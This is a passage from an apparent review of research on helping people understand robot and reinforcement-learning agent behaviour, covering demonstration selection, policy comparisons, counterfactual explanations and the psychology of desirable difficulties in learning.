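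The program assigns a probability to each belief the viewer might hold. The 2022 version ruled out a belief once a demonstration contradicted it. The new version only lowers the belief's probability, and lowers it most when the belief is far from fitting what the viewer saw, because a viewer may not learn what a demonstration shows. If someone predicts that the robot will make a four-step detour around one muddy square, they are answering as if crossing mud is at least as bad as taking four steps. The program then raises the probability of beliefs that match this answer, even if an earlier demonstration should have ruled them out.

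Each lesson covers a few related ideas, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud. The program gives demonstrations and then a test. After a wrong answer, it shows the person's route beside the correct one, gives a simpler demonstration of what they missed, and tests them again. If they are still wrong, it continues with tests and corrections until they answer correctly before starting the next lesson.

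Lee and colleagues compared three versions, each with 68 people. The open version gave only demonstrations. The partial version added a test after each lesson and showed the correct answer to people who got it wrong. The full version also gave the extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every version, at 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the harder skateboard task. Afterwards, people predicted routes in six new environments per task. The researchers scored these predictions by *regret*, which is how much less reward a person's route earns than the best route, so lower is better.

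| Version | Average regret | Regret on the skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Partial | 0.29 | – |
| Full | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full version reduced regret by 43% compared with the open version (p = 0.027), mostly because of the skateboard task. The partial version did not differ significantly from either.

The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from modelling the viewer's beliefs. People in the full version also had more practice at predicting routes, which the final tests required, and people in the open version had none. A fairer test of the belief model would give everyone the same kinds of practice and choose the extra demonstrations at random for some people.

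Measured understanding rose without a detectable change in felt understanding. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between versions (p = 0.41), and neither did their ratings of how much each demonstration or test had helped. They rated their understanding lower on the skateboard task (3.34 out of 5) than on the delivery task (3.90), so the ratings reflected how hard the task was but not how well the teaching had worked.

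People found the partial version the least pleasant. On the skateboard task, they rated it 2.64 for usability, compared with 3.21 for the open version (p = 0.006), and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated when they learn they are wrong and get no further help. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* starts from this partial version and adds deliberately wrong demonstrations.

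### Letting people choose their own examples

Viewers may know better than a program what puzzles them. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people place a simulated robot in any situation and see what it would do next. Twenty-four people each learned about three robots: one that did rescue work, one that moved around a room and one that sorted recycling. Each person used a different method for each robot, either watching examples a program chose, choosing all the examples themselves, or mixing the two. They could see 25 of each robot's actions, and then answered 20 questions about what it would do in other situations.

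People who mixed the two methods scored higher on average than people who only watched, for all three robots. The largest difference was for the recycling robot, where the averages were 90% and 68%. But each of those averages comes from only eight people, and the differences between the methods were not significant overall (p = 0.17). The mixed method also used a newer algorithm to choose the program's examples, so interactivity may not be the only reason for its higher scores. People who chose every example themselves did about as well as people who mixed the methods.

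The method did significantly affect how people rated the learning experience (p = 0.049), and 92% said that choosing their own examples was important. One participant explained that the program's examples brought up new cases, and that choosing examples let people test ideas about them. Someone who chooses every example may never think to test the case that matters, such as the delivery robot beside a ditch.

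The recycling robot could be in about 80,000 states, yet many people found it intuitive. The room robot had only 400, but many found it the hardest to understand, perhaps because it sometimes drove backwards. The number of situations a robot can face is therefore a poor guide to what will confuse people, which supports choosing examples based on what people expect.

### How much information is worth the effort?

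More informative examples usually take more work to understand. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) studied this trade-off with maps of a reward function instead of demonstrations. In one task, each of the 25 squares in a grid had its own reward, and people saw a map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups.

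The researchers describe each map by two numbers. *Complexity* is how many bits of information the map gives about which square is which. *Distortion* is the average squared error when someone uses the map to estimate each square's reward. Suppose four squares have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.9. A map that groups the two good squares together and the two bad squares together has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.0025. A map that pairs 0.9 with −0.9 and 0.8 with −0.8 also has a complexity of 1 bit, but its distortion is 0.725 because the average reward in each group is zero.

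To find the best maps, Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck method, which maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

The first term measures how much the map Z reveals about the rewards Y, and the second measures the map's complexity, where X stands for the squares. A larger β gives simpler maps. The researchers also made maps that grouped the squares by something irrelevant, such as their column, to raise distortion without changing complexity.

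The analysis covered answers from 45 people for two versions of the grid. The higher the distortion, the worse people did at ranking the rewards (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97) and at planning a good route (−0.68 and −0.63). The correlation between complexity and reported workload was significant in one version (0.53) but not in the other (0.23). In a second task, people learned the values of different colours. Distortion again made their rankings worse but had no clear effect on their routes, perhaps because they had to translate the colour map into a separate grid.

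Extra effort alone doesn't show that people are learning. People have to work to read a detailed map of the columns but learn little about the rewards from it, and a demonstration full of irrelevant mud patches could have the same problem. The higher effort in the 2022 demonstration study was worthwhile only to the extent that people also predicted better, which they did on hard tests.

### When the model of the viewer is wrong

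A program can choose the wrong examples if it models viewers as reasoning more precisely than they do. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) used a simulated self-driving car in 21,216 possible highway situations. For a viewer who reasons exactly, the program needed to show only one trip, because every other candidate reward function would have produced an at least slightly different path, but people cannot see such small differences.

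The researchers then tried five models of viewers who reason less exactly and tested the resulting examples on 161 people. Participants picked the car's path in new situations from four options and said how confident they were. The best model assumed that viewers reject a reward function only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Its examples led to better scores than the single trip (p = 0.025), although the researchers picked this model for the comparison because it had done best. Most of the other models did little better than exact reasoning. The number of examples shown had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.03).

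These scores combine felt and measured understanding. A correct answer scored the person's confidence rating, from 1 to 7, and a wrong answer scored the negative of that rating. A higher average could mean that people were right more often, or only that they were less sure of their wrong answers.

One-sided examples also misled people. Those who saw the car merge in front of another vehicle but never behind one tended to think that it always merged in front, and they did worse than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the program to include every type of manoeuvre, and its examples then led to significantly better scores than random trips did (p = 0.049). Neither the viewer model nor the wider coverage achieved this alone. For the delivery robot, this would mean showing both a detour and a drive through the mud, even if a perfect reasoner would need only one.

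Some people predict what a robot will do by recalling the most similar case they have seen, instead of reasoning about rewards. Lage and colleagues tested summaries designed for each approach with 147 people. In an unfamiliar task, predicting an agent's choice of HIV treatment, 78% of people described looking for similar cases. They got 45% of the answers right with a summary designed for that approach and 33% with one designed for people who infer rewards, where guessing would have scored 25%. In a simple grid task, more people described reasoning about rewards, and the type of summary made no significant difference (38% and 37%). The few who clearly reasoned about rewards did much better in the grid task than those who looked for similar cases (66% and 27%).

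A person may also change approach. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, some people's comments suggested that they switched between inferring rewards and memorising patterns. Inferring rewards was more common among people who saw five demonstrations than among those who saw two or three. A program might therefore show typical cases first, which help people who are matching patterns, and finely balanced ones later.

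Tests during the lesson can reveal that a viewer is wrong, but the program may still infer the wrong reason. Some of Lage and colleagues' participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said only the colour of the tiles mattered. A program that considers only colour weights would treat their wrong answers as mistakes about colour and keep correcting a belief they did not hold. The method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* also chooses demonstrations from an estimate of what the user believes about the reward, so it could make the same error. In simulations, Qian and Unhelkar's program still improved users' knowledge when its model of them was wrong, but simulated users cannot invent explanations that the researchers did not think of.

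The robot may also depart from the model, since the inequality for the second yard holds only if the robot chose the best route by its own weights. Suppose its weights penalize mud heavily, and it drove through only because the mud looked like a dry path on its camera. A viewer who relies on the inequality will wrongly conclude that the penalty is small, and will be surprised when the robot sees the next patch clearly and makes a long detour around it.

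## Do side-by-side and what-if contrasts improve people's judgement of an agent?

Someone who watches a robot make a single trip has to imagine what it would have done in other circumstances, or what a different robot would have done in its place, and may imagine this wrongly. In the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, people who watched videos of an agent trained to eat dots recognised its goal in 41 answers and mistook it for an agent that hunts energy pills and ghosts in 46. A contrast shows the alternative directly, and can vary the policy, the situation or the action, as the delivery robot illustrates.

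| What varies | What stays the same | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The situation | An old and a new version of the robot at the same patch of mud |
| The situation | The policy | The robot going round the mud, and the same robot driving straight on when the mud is gone |
| The action | The policy and the situation | The robot's detour, and a simulation of what would have followed if it had driven into the mud |

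These contrasts suit different decisions. A buyer needs to see how two policies differ, while an engineer who suspects a faulty sensor needs to know which details of the scene affect what the robot does.

### Where two agents part ways

In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir describe a program that finds situations in which two agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, plays a game, and at every step the program checks which action the other agent would take. If the actions differ, the program records the other agent playing alone for a few steps, then returns the game to the point where they differed. The program later swaps the roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

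This usually produces far too many disagreements to show, so the program ranks them by

importance = |V(s_leader) − V(s_other)|

Here s_leader and s_other are the states that the two agents reach after the same number of steps. V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one delivery robot drives through the mud and reaches the door, a state with estimated values of 0.9 and 0.8. The other is still on its detour, in a state with estimated values of 0.6 and 0.7. The importance is 1.7 − 1.3 = 0.4. If the robots had passed a bush on different sides and ended up on the same square, the importance would be zero, even if each had rated the other's route much lower than its own.

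Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people, using three Frogger-playing agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw disagreements, with both agents on the screen at once, and the other saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. The disagreement group was significantly better at choosing the stronger player in all three pairs (p = 0.018 for the two weaker agents, p < 0.0001 for the other pairs). The HIGHLIGHTS group did poorly, apparently because of one clip in which the best agent's frog leapt between logs and looked indecisive. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so measured understanding was higher in the disagreement group without a detectable difference in felt understanding.

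The program chose more revealing situations for the disagreement group, and the display made the agents easier for them to compare. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The scores of the two weaker agents are also averages over only ten games, so it is less certain which of them was really better.

The benefit was smaller when 45 people judged what simulated cars were rewarded for, such as speed or keeping their distance. Clips of disagreements led to significantly better answers for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car rewarded for keeping its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other car favoured. On one question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with disagreements, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In those clips, a car rewarded for keeping its distance drove fast in an empty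 lane, so it looked less careful than it was. Again, confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly, and most people found the two kinds of summary equally helpful.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same definition of disagreement to compare what two agents prefer. Any method based on disagreement leaves out what the agents have in common. If neither of two delivery robots has learned about ditches, both will keep driving straight beside one, and the method will find no disagreement.

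### Has the update made the agent better?

A robot that learns from its user changes over time, and the user has to judge whether each change is an improvement. Solomon and colleagues studied this with an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for a lava tile and 0.1 for each step.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent on one board and corrected the moves they disagreed with. A program then searched a set of policies trained in advance for the one that best matched all their corrections so far. Participants knew that this new policy could be better or worse than the old one. The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups:

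- 69 people read only that the agent had changed, and received the new policy automatically.
- 62 people compared the old and new policies on the familiar board, where they had just made their corrections.
- 76 people compared them on a random board.
- 73 people compared them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The last three groups all watched the policies side by side, so differences between them come from the choice of board rather than the display.

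The researchers gave each choice two scores, one for whether the person had picked the better policy for the familiar board and one for whether they had picked the policy that was better on average over 18 boards.

| | Familiar board | Most different board |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the familiar board, when the update had improved the agent | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct about all boards, when the update had made the agent worse | 42.0% | 72.7% |
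| Average rating for showing what the feedback had changed | 5.06 | 4.55 |
| Average satisfaction | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the most different board were best at judging the policies across all boards (p = 0.003 against the familiar-board group and p < 0.0001 against the other two groups). The advantage was largest when the update had made the policy worse. In those cases, people who saw the familiar board kept the worse policy more often than not.

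The percentages and the test statistic for harmful updates correspond to 56 correct decisions out of 77 and 29 out of 69. Both totals exceed the number of people in the group, so some people made more than one decision. The test treats every decision as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but this is unlikely to explain the 31-percentage-point gap.

People who saw the familiar board judged what would happen on that board more accurately than people who saw the most different board (p = 0.04), mainly because they recognised improvements more often. For harmful updates, the two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably, even on the familiar board.

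The familiar board gives too favourable a view of an update because the program picked the new policy to match corrections made there. In the group that received every update automatically, the new policy beat the old one in 74% of comparisons on the familiar board, but in only 65% on average across all boards. For example, a user might correct the delivery robot for driving through mud. In a replay of the same yard, the robot now goes round the mud, and the user is pleased. The replay does not show that the robot will take a 20-step detour in the next yard to avoid a single muddy square.

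People rated the familiar board higher than the most different board for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (p = 0.042). They were right, because a replay of the same situation shows the change most directly, but it is weak evidence of whether the change helped in other situations. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the boards, so a designer choosing by satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the board that best exposed harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues report no confidence ratings for individual choices, so it is unclear how sure people were when they accepted a worse policy.

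People who saw the most different boards ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 after random boards (p = 0.037) and 8.11 with automatic updates (p < 0.0001). They were also the most likely to let the agent play the final game for their bonus, but they differed significantly only from people who saw random boards (one-sided p = 0.02).

In this group alone, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). This suggests that people in this group relied on the agent more when it was good. But appropriate reliance also depends on how well the person would have played, which the comparison leaves out. They rated their agent slightly below themselves on average (3.64, where 4 meant equal skill).

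### Changing one thing in the picture

To contrast two situations, a designer needs ones that are nearly alike but lead the agent to act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) used the video game Space Invaders to compare two ways of finding such situations.

The simpler way to find a contrast is to search a recording. Their program looked through 25 million frames and, from those where the agent had acted differently than in the current frame, picked the one most similar to it. It measured similarity by comparing the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which Huang and colleagues also used to group critical states.

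The other way is to generate a new image. One network learns to describe a scene while leaving out whatever would reveal the agent's choice of action. A second network learns to redraw the scene from this description and the agent's action probabilities. The program then adjusts the agent's internal numbers until a different action becomes likely, and redraws the scene with the new probabilities. In one example, an agent that had been moving left and shooting would instead move right if a single enemy were missing. Coloured highlights mark what changed.

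Sixty people tried to identify which of two agents could not see its own ship, a fault that left the two agents' scores about equal. Participants watched a full game by each agent. They then studied ten pairs of scenes per agent, ticked the objects that each agent seemed to pay attention to, and saw a chart of their own answers before choosing again. Half the participants saw generated images, and the rest saw the nearest recorded frames.

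| Contrast | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the fault before seeing the contrasts, and random guessing would get both the agent and the fault right 12.5% of the time. The recorded frames were real but often differed from the original in many ways at once, with several enemies added or removed. People could not tell which difference mattered, as structural alignment would predict. The fall from 63% to 47% was not significant (p = 0.14), but people who saw recorded frames clearly gained little. Even so, all 60 participants, including those people, said the explanations were useful.

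The generated images helped even though most were not true counterfactuals. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) later tested the method on the same two agents in *GANterfactual-RL*, only 17% to 18% of its images made the agent take the intended action. They helped because the images for the faulty agent never moved its ship, so viewers could infer that the agent ignored the ship. An altered image can therefore reveal what an agent ignores even if it doesn't change the agent's action as intended.

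### Better understanding, lower satisfaction

Huber and colleagues wanted to show how a scene must change for the agent to act differently, as well as which objects matter. Their program sorts game images by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a network to turn an image from one group into an image from another. The training penalises images that look unrealistic, images that seem to belong to the wrong group, and changes that the network cannot reverse to recover the original. The last penalty discourages unnecessary changes. Depending on the agent, it took the intended action in 46% to 70% of the resulting images, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. Many of the new images could therefore still mislead a viewer about what the agent would do.

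The researchers tested both methods with three Pacman agents. One tried to score points in the normal way, which gives the most for eating ghosts that have turned blue, one tried to eat power pills, and one tried to avoid ghosts. Participants saw five important moments for each agent, along with its actions. Everyone except the control group could also move a slider that gradually changed each image into a counterfactual. Participants then chose the objects that mattered most to each agent and scored one point for each agent they got right.

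| What people saw | People | Understanding (out of 3) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 | – |

The new method led to significantly better understanding than no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and than the older method (p = 0.038). The comparison with the control group, which saw no counterfactuals, may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people who had the new method and nobody from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the control group.

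The older method significantly lowered satisfaction (p = 0.004) but seems to have raised understanding. The researchers had expected it to mislead people, so they tested only whether it made understanding worse (p = 0.953). A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09 in favour of the older method, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Huber and colleagues' figures suggest that the new method lowered satisfaction, although they report that it did not raise it. They tested only whether people with the new method were *more* satisfied than the controls, and found p = 0.996. A value so close to 1 means that the difference went strongly the other way, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008. Several people complained about visual flaws in the images, and the extra work of interpreting the images may also have put people off. These are ratings of satisfaction, so they do not show whether people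 felt less sure of their answers.

Better understanding of the agents' objectives did not help people choose between them. Participants said which agent they would pick to score more points and which to survive longer, and the groups did not differ significantly. This task also required knowledge of the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about 6,490 steps and scored 944 points on average, while the one trained on the normal score survived 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone who correctly identified both objectives could still choose the wrong agent by assuming, as people often do, that an agent that survives longer will score more.

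### What would the other action have led to?

An altered image shows what would change the agent's choice, but not what the agent gains by that choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, a method that shows this gain. It makes a simulated car take its second-best action once, then return to its normal policy for several steps. Viewers see the original car and the alternative one start from the same spot and move apart.

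Forcing a single action is often not enough to reveal a difference. The researchers first picked moments with a large gap between action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those moments, returning to the original path was so much better for the car that the two journeys looked almost identical. They therefore switched to picking moments by how much the values of the final positions differed, much as in the comparison of two agents. The alternative journey still starts with a single unusual move, so it may not be the one a viewer has in mind. The 2021 method of Lee and colleagues has the same weakness.

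The experiments used three cars that put different weights on speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which of two goals each car weighted more heavily. The explanations showed the alternative journeys, charts that split the value of an action into its sources, or both. A control group watched ordinary clips. In one study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, and in the other, 49 people each saw all three.

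| What people saw | Correct, 115 people | Confidence (out of 5) | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | – | 5.40 | – |
| Alternative journeys | 42% | 4.04 | 4.90 | 40% |
| Charts | 45% | 3.80 | 5.06 | 48% |
| Journeys and charts | 64% | 4.03 | 5.29 | 63% |

The confidence and satisfaction figures come from the larger study. People who saw both explanations gave significantly more correct answers than those in any other group. The journeys and the charts did not differ significantly when shown separately. The researchers report no test of the journeys alone against ordinary clips, so it is uncertain whether a what-if video helps by itself. People who saw only the journeys scored 42%, which the researchers describe as better than guessing, but that would be below chance if there were only two answers to choose from, as their sample question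 suggests.

Accuracy varied widely, but people's ratings hardly changed. No difference in confidence or satisfaction was significant in either study. The people who watched ordinary clips were the least accurate, yet gave the highest average satisfaction rating. When the 49 people ranked the three explanations, 28 put the alternative journeys first and 26 put the combination last, although they had answered most accurately with it. Some found the combination confusing. It was also always shown last in that study, so practice may have helped raise its accuracy score, but the larger study found almost the same advantage without this problem.

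### A large difference in a rare situation

The most different case is unusual by definition, so a viewer may conclude that two policies differ more than they do. It can even make the better policy look worse. Suppose an old policy scores 10 on each of 18 boards, and a new one scores 10.5 on 17 of them and 4 on the last. The new policy averages 10.14, but the program will pick the one board where it loses by six points, and a viewer who sees only that board will reject the better policy.

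This evidently did not happen often enough to cancel the benefit in Solomon and colleagues' study, since people who saw the most different board judged the policies most accurately overall. But the study used a small set of ready-made policies on simple boards, and the researchers warn that their way of choosing boards may not work elsewhere. They also asked only which policy was better, so someone could answer correctly and still greatly overestimate the difference. That would matter if switching policies cost money or if the new policy were safer in some other respect.

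Choosing more typical cases would avoid the exaggeration, but people learned less from them. People made worse judgements from random boards than from the most different boards. When Amitai and colleagues chose moments by how often the car encountered them, people often did worse than chance unless they saw both the journeys and the charts. Two good policies act alike most of the time, so a typical clip may show no difference between them.

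A compromise is to look for an informative contrast among situations that the agent is likely to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, do this for contrasts between two situations. An altered image may show a scene that could never occur, or one that the agent would hardly ever get into. Their program instead searches for a short series of actions that leads from the present situation to one where the agent would choose differently. It penalises long series, series that often fail to produce the promised action because the surroundings change by chance, and series that the agent itself would be unlikely to follow. The last penalty is

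F = 1 − p(a₁) × p(a₂) × …

where each p is the probability that the agent would take that action. Suppose the delivery robot would ring the bell after two more moves, which it makes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The penalty is only 0.28. If the first move led across a flower bed and had a probability of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.92, and the program would look for a more typical contrast.

In a test with 121 people, those who saw these contrasts predicted an agent's next action correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for those who saw images made by the method of Huber and colleagues (p = 0.0185). They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, so felt and measured understanding rose together here. They were no better at choosing between two agents with different priorities (53% against 59% correct, p = 0.65). The gain in prediction may be partly due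 to a weak comparison method, because the image method was designed for video games and often produced impossible scenes on this small grid. The study also had no group without counterfactuals.

The setting limits all these findings about altered situations. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for such agents only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. A physical robot encounters far more varied scenes, and a program that alters its camera image can get the scene wrong in many more ways.

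Solomon and colleagues suggest that comparisons between policies show both the familiar board and the most different one, so that users can see what their feedback changed and where the update might do harm. As with clips of failures, a caption should add how often the harm occurs. In the example with 18 boards, the caption could show that the new policy does half a point better on 17 boards and six points worse on the one in the clip.

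## Why can a lesson that feels worse teach more?

Like other learners, people who watch robots misjudge which examples teach them most. Students often prefer lessons that leave them with lower test scores, and psychologists have studied the reasons for decades. Their explanation helps predict when harder examples of a robot's behaviour should improve understanding and when the difficulty will only confuse people.

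The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish *performance*, what someone can do during practice, from *learning*, a lasting change they can draw on later or in new situations. Suppose a viewer watches the delivery robot cross damp grass five times and correctly predicts that it will do so a sixth time. The viewer could do this just by remembering the last clip. A better test of learning would be to ask for predictions a week later, in a new yard with damp grass on one side and wet grass on the other. According to *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect*, decades of research show that performance during teaching is an unreliable guide to lasting, flexible knowledge.

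A *desirable difficulty* is a condition that makes practice harder or slower but improves later retention or transfer (applying knowledge to new cases). *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), an overview of the field, gives three examples: testing yourself instead of rereading, spreading study over several sessions, and *interleaving* (mixing examples of different kinds instead of showing each kind in a block). It attributes the benefits to deeper thinking. Learners hardly have to think about a second example that comes straight after the first, but if they have partly forgotten the first, they have to work it out again.

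### Why ease feels like learning

People cannot observe their own learning directly, so they judge it from clues. One clue is *fluency*, or how easily they take something in. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, explain how fluency misleads learners. When two similar examples come in a row, the second is easy to take in because the first is still fresh. Learners take this ease as a sign of how much they have learned, but it comes from the order of the examples, and they will not have that help in a later test. For the same reason, they underrate methods that cause hesitation or mistakes.

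Fluency can be a fair guide to which of two tasks a person knows better, but it is a poor guide to which of two methods teaches the same task better. The ratings in Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment fit this pattern, since they reflected how hard the task was but not how well it was taught.

Watching a robot may be especially likely to mislead people about how much they have learned. *The Increasing Importance of Learning How to Learn* (Bjork and Yan, 2014) lists watching someone else carry out a procedure among everyday cases in which people misjudge their learning. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists moving pictures among the factors that may make viewers overestimate their understanding of an explainer video.

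### Twelve painters

Kornell and Bjork expected interleaving to make an artist's style harder to learn, because seeing several works by one artist in a row should make their common features easier to notice. They showed 120 students 72 landscapes and skyscapes, six by each of 12 mostly little-known artists, for three seconds each. They presented six artists' paintings in blocks, one artist per block, and mixed the other six artists' paintings together. After a 15-second distraction, the students named the artists of 48 new paintings and learned after each answer whether they were right.

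On the first 12 test paintings, students correctly identified 61% of the interleaved artists and 35% of the blocked ones. Guessing among the 12 names would have been right about 8% of the time. Over the whole test, 78% of students did better with interleaving. But when Kornell and Bjork asked which arrangement had helped them learn more, 78% said blocking had helped at least as much. At least 56% of the students therefore did better with interleaving without recognising its advantage.

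Feedback on 48 answers did not correct this impression, perhaps because students could not connect their results with how they had studied. The researchers asked 28 of them whether each artist's paintings had appeared in a block. For artists shown in blocks, they were right 55% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. They seem to have judged the two arrangements by how studying had felt.

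A second experiment tested whether interleaving had only helped students remember the artists' names. The 80 students just had to say whether each new painting was by an artist they had studied. They recognised 77% of the paintings by interleaved artists and 67% of those by blocked artists, with similar rates of false alarms. Of the 72 who thought one arrangement had worked better, 64 chose blocking.

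Kornell and Bjork suggest that interleaving helps because it places work by different artists side by side, which makes it easier to see what distinguishes them. A pair of near misses likewise makes it easier to see what distinguishes two cases of a robot's behaviour. The students took their test moments after studying, so interleaving's advantage does not depend on a long delay.

### Rereading and remembering

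The advantage of *retrieval practice*, which means recalling material from memory, takes longer to appear. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 students a short passage about the sun or sea otters. Some read it in four study periods. Others spent the last period, or the last three, writing down everything they remembered, without feedback. All then rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. Half took a final test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

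| How students studied | Expected memory in a week (out of 7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read the passage were the most confident about how much they would remember a week later. They remembered the most after five minutes but the least after a week, even though they had read the passage about 14 times on average, compared with about three times for the students who recalled it three times. In a separate experiment with 120 students, those who tried to recall a passage once remembered 68% of it two days later, compared with 54% for those who read it a second time.

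Researchers who test people's understanding of a robot right after a lesson could therefore miss the benefit of retrieval practice, or even find a disadvantage. However, Roediger and Karpicke's students only had to recall the passage they had read. To predict what a robot will do in a new yard, people must also apply what they remember.

### Physics classes that felt worse

A harder lesson can also teach students more by the time it ends. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided the students in each course between two rooms. One room had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids. The other covered the same topics in the same order with the methods swapped, so all 149 students in the analysis experienced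 both methods.

The lectures and active classes used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lectures, the instructor solved sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the solution. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

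Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a student who was average after a lecture would rise to about the 68th percentile on the test and fall to about the 29th on felt learning. The main measure of felt learning combined four questions, but the question about how much students had learned gave almost the same result on its own.

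In follow-up interviews described by The Hechinger Report, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Deslauriers and colleagues conclude that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning less. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019) tested this explanation in *Perceiving effort as poor learning* and found that learners who felt a study method took more effort tended to think it less effective, and were then less likely to choose it.

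*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar difference across ordinary courses. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot. The students were not randomly assigned to these classes, so other differences between the courses may have contributed.

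Active classes sometimes feel better than passive ones. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. After interactive sessions, the students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher than after passive ones. They spent only a minute or two discussing each multiple-choice question before the instructor explained the answer, and they had worked in teams during their first year. The brief discussions, quick corrections and familiar format may have made the sessions feel more productive, although the experiment did not test this.

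Students may also come to appreciate active classes with experience. In *Study shows students in 'active learning' classrooms learn more than they think* (Reuell, 2019), Deslauriers says that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course his group converted to active learning. One of his co-authors now shows students the results of the experiment on the first day of class. Viewers who have only a single session with a robot get little chance to find out that harder examples are helping them.

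### Videos that voice misconceptions

In the experiments with paintings, passages and physics classes, researchers kept the material the same and changed how people studied it. Robot researchers often change the material too, by adding failures or near misses. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, came closer to this with physics videos. Many students believe, for example, that an object needs a constant push to keep moving. Mead (2023), who studies science education, says it was unclear whether addressing such beliefs in a video would help students or just give them more to think about.

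Muller and colleagues randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four videos about Newton's first and second laws.

| Video | What students saw |
|---|---|
| Exposition | A concise explanation in the style of a lecture |
| Extended exposition | The same explanation with extra interesting information |
| Refutation | The explanation, with common misconceptions stated and refuted |
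| Dialogue | A student and a tutor discussing the same material as in the refutation |

Students who watched the dialogue did better afterwards than those who watched a tutor explain only the correct physics. Someone who hears a correct explanation can fit it to a mistaken belief they already hold without noticing the conflict, which is harder to miss when another student voices that belief.

Another paper, *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change* (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008), explored ways to make students do more useful mental work while watching a video. Many designers of educational videos had focused on reducing unnecessary work. A designer can do both by removing distractions while still making viewers think hard about the physics.

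A robot's designer could make a similar video in which one speaker predicts that the delivery robot will avoid all mud, just before it drives through a muddy square to save four steps. This differs from an erroneous example because the mistake is in the speaker's prediction, and the robot acts as it normally would.

### What people discover when they explain

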